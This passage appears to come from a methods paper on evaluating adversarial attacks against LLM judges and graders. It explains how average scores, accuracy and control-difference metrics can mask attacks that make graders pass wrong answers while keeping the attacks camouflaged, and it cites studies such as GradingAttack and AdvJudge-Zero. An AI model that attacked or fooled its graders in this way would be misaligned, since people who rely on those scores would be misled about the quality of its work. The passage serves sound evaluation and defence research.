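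The mean score shift across a whole batch can be just as misleading, as with the garbled texts. As an extreme example, suppose the original scores average 6, which is a pass, and an attack makes the scorer give every text a 6. The mean doesn't change, but every text that had failed now passes. A plot of the new scores against the old ones would show this, as would the share of texts that pass.

The ceiling has a similar effect in the results from Raina and colleagues. The attack on overall quality scores added 1.70 points for chat replies and only 1.01 for summaries. But the summaries could have gained at most 1.27 points, and they ended with the higher average score.

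Accuracy can stay the same while many grades change. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and a grader passes 50 of those and none of the wrong ones, so that its accuracy is 90%. An attack then makes it pass all 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Twenty grades have risen, half of them undeservedly, but the accuracy is still 90%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GradingAttack*, make this a goal in their attacks on seven older open models. They call an attack well camouflaged if the grader keeps almost all of its original accuracy. (Their formula has a flaw, though. For the same success rate, it gives an attack that leaves 1% of the original accuracy the same score as one that leaves 99%.)

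Sometimes the published numbers fit both a failed attack and a partly successful one. In Li and colleagues' study of five graders, Llama-3.1-8B with a warning in its instructions raised its score for 20% of the answers that carried the automatically refined attack, but its average score fell by 4.6% of the scale. The rises could be noise, or the attack may have worked on some answers while the grader penalised others for containing it. Testing harmless additions of the same length would help settle this by showing how many scores rise without an attack.

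Reporting only the difference between the acceptance rates of an attack and a control can hide a weakness in the judge. If the AdvJudge-Zero experiments had used their one ordinary word as the control, subtracting its acceptance rate would have made the attack strings look only moderately effective, even though the judge accepts that irrelevant word as the solution to at least half of the problems. Researchers therefore need to report the control's acceptance rate alongside the difference.
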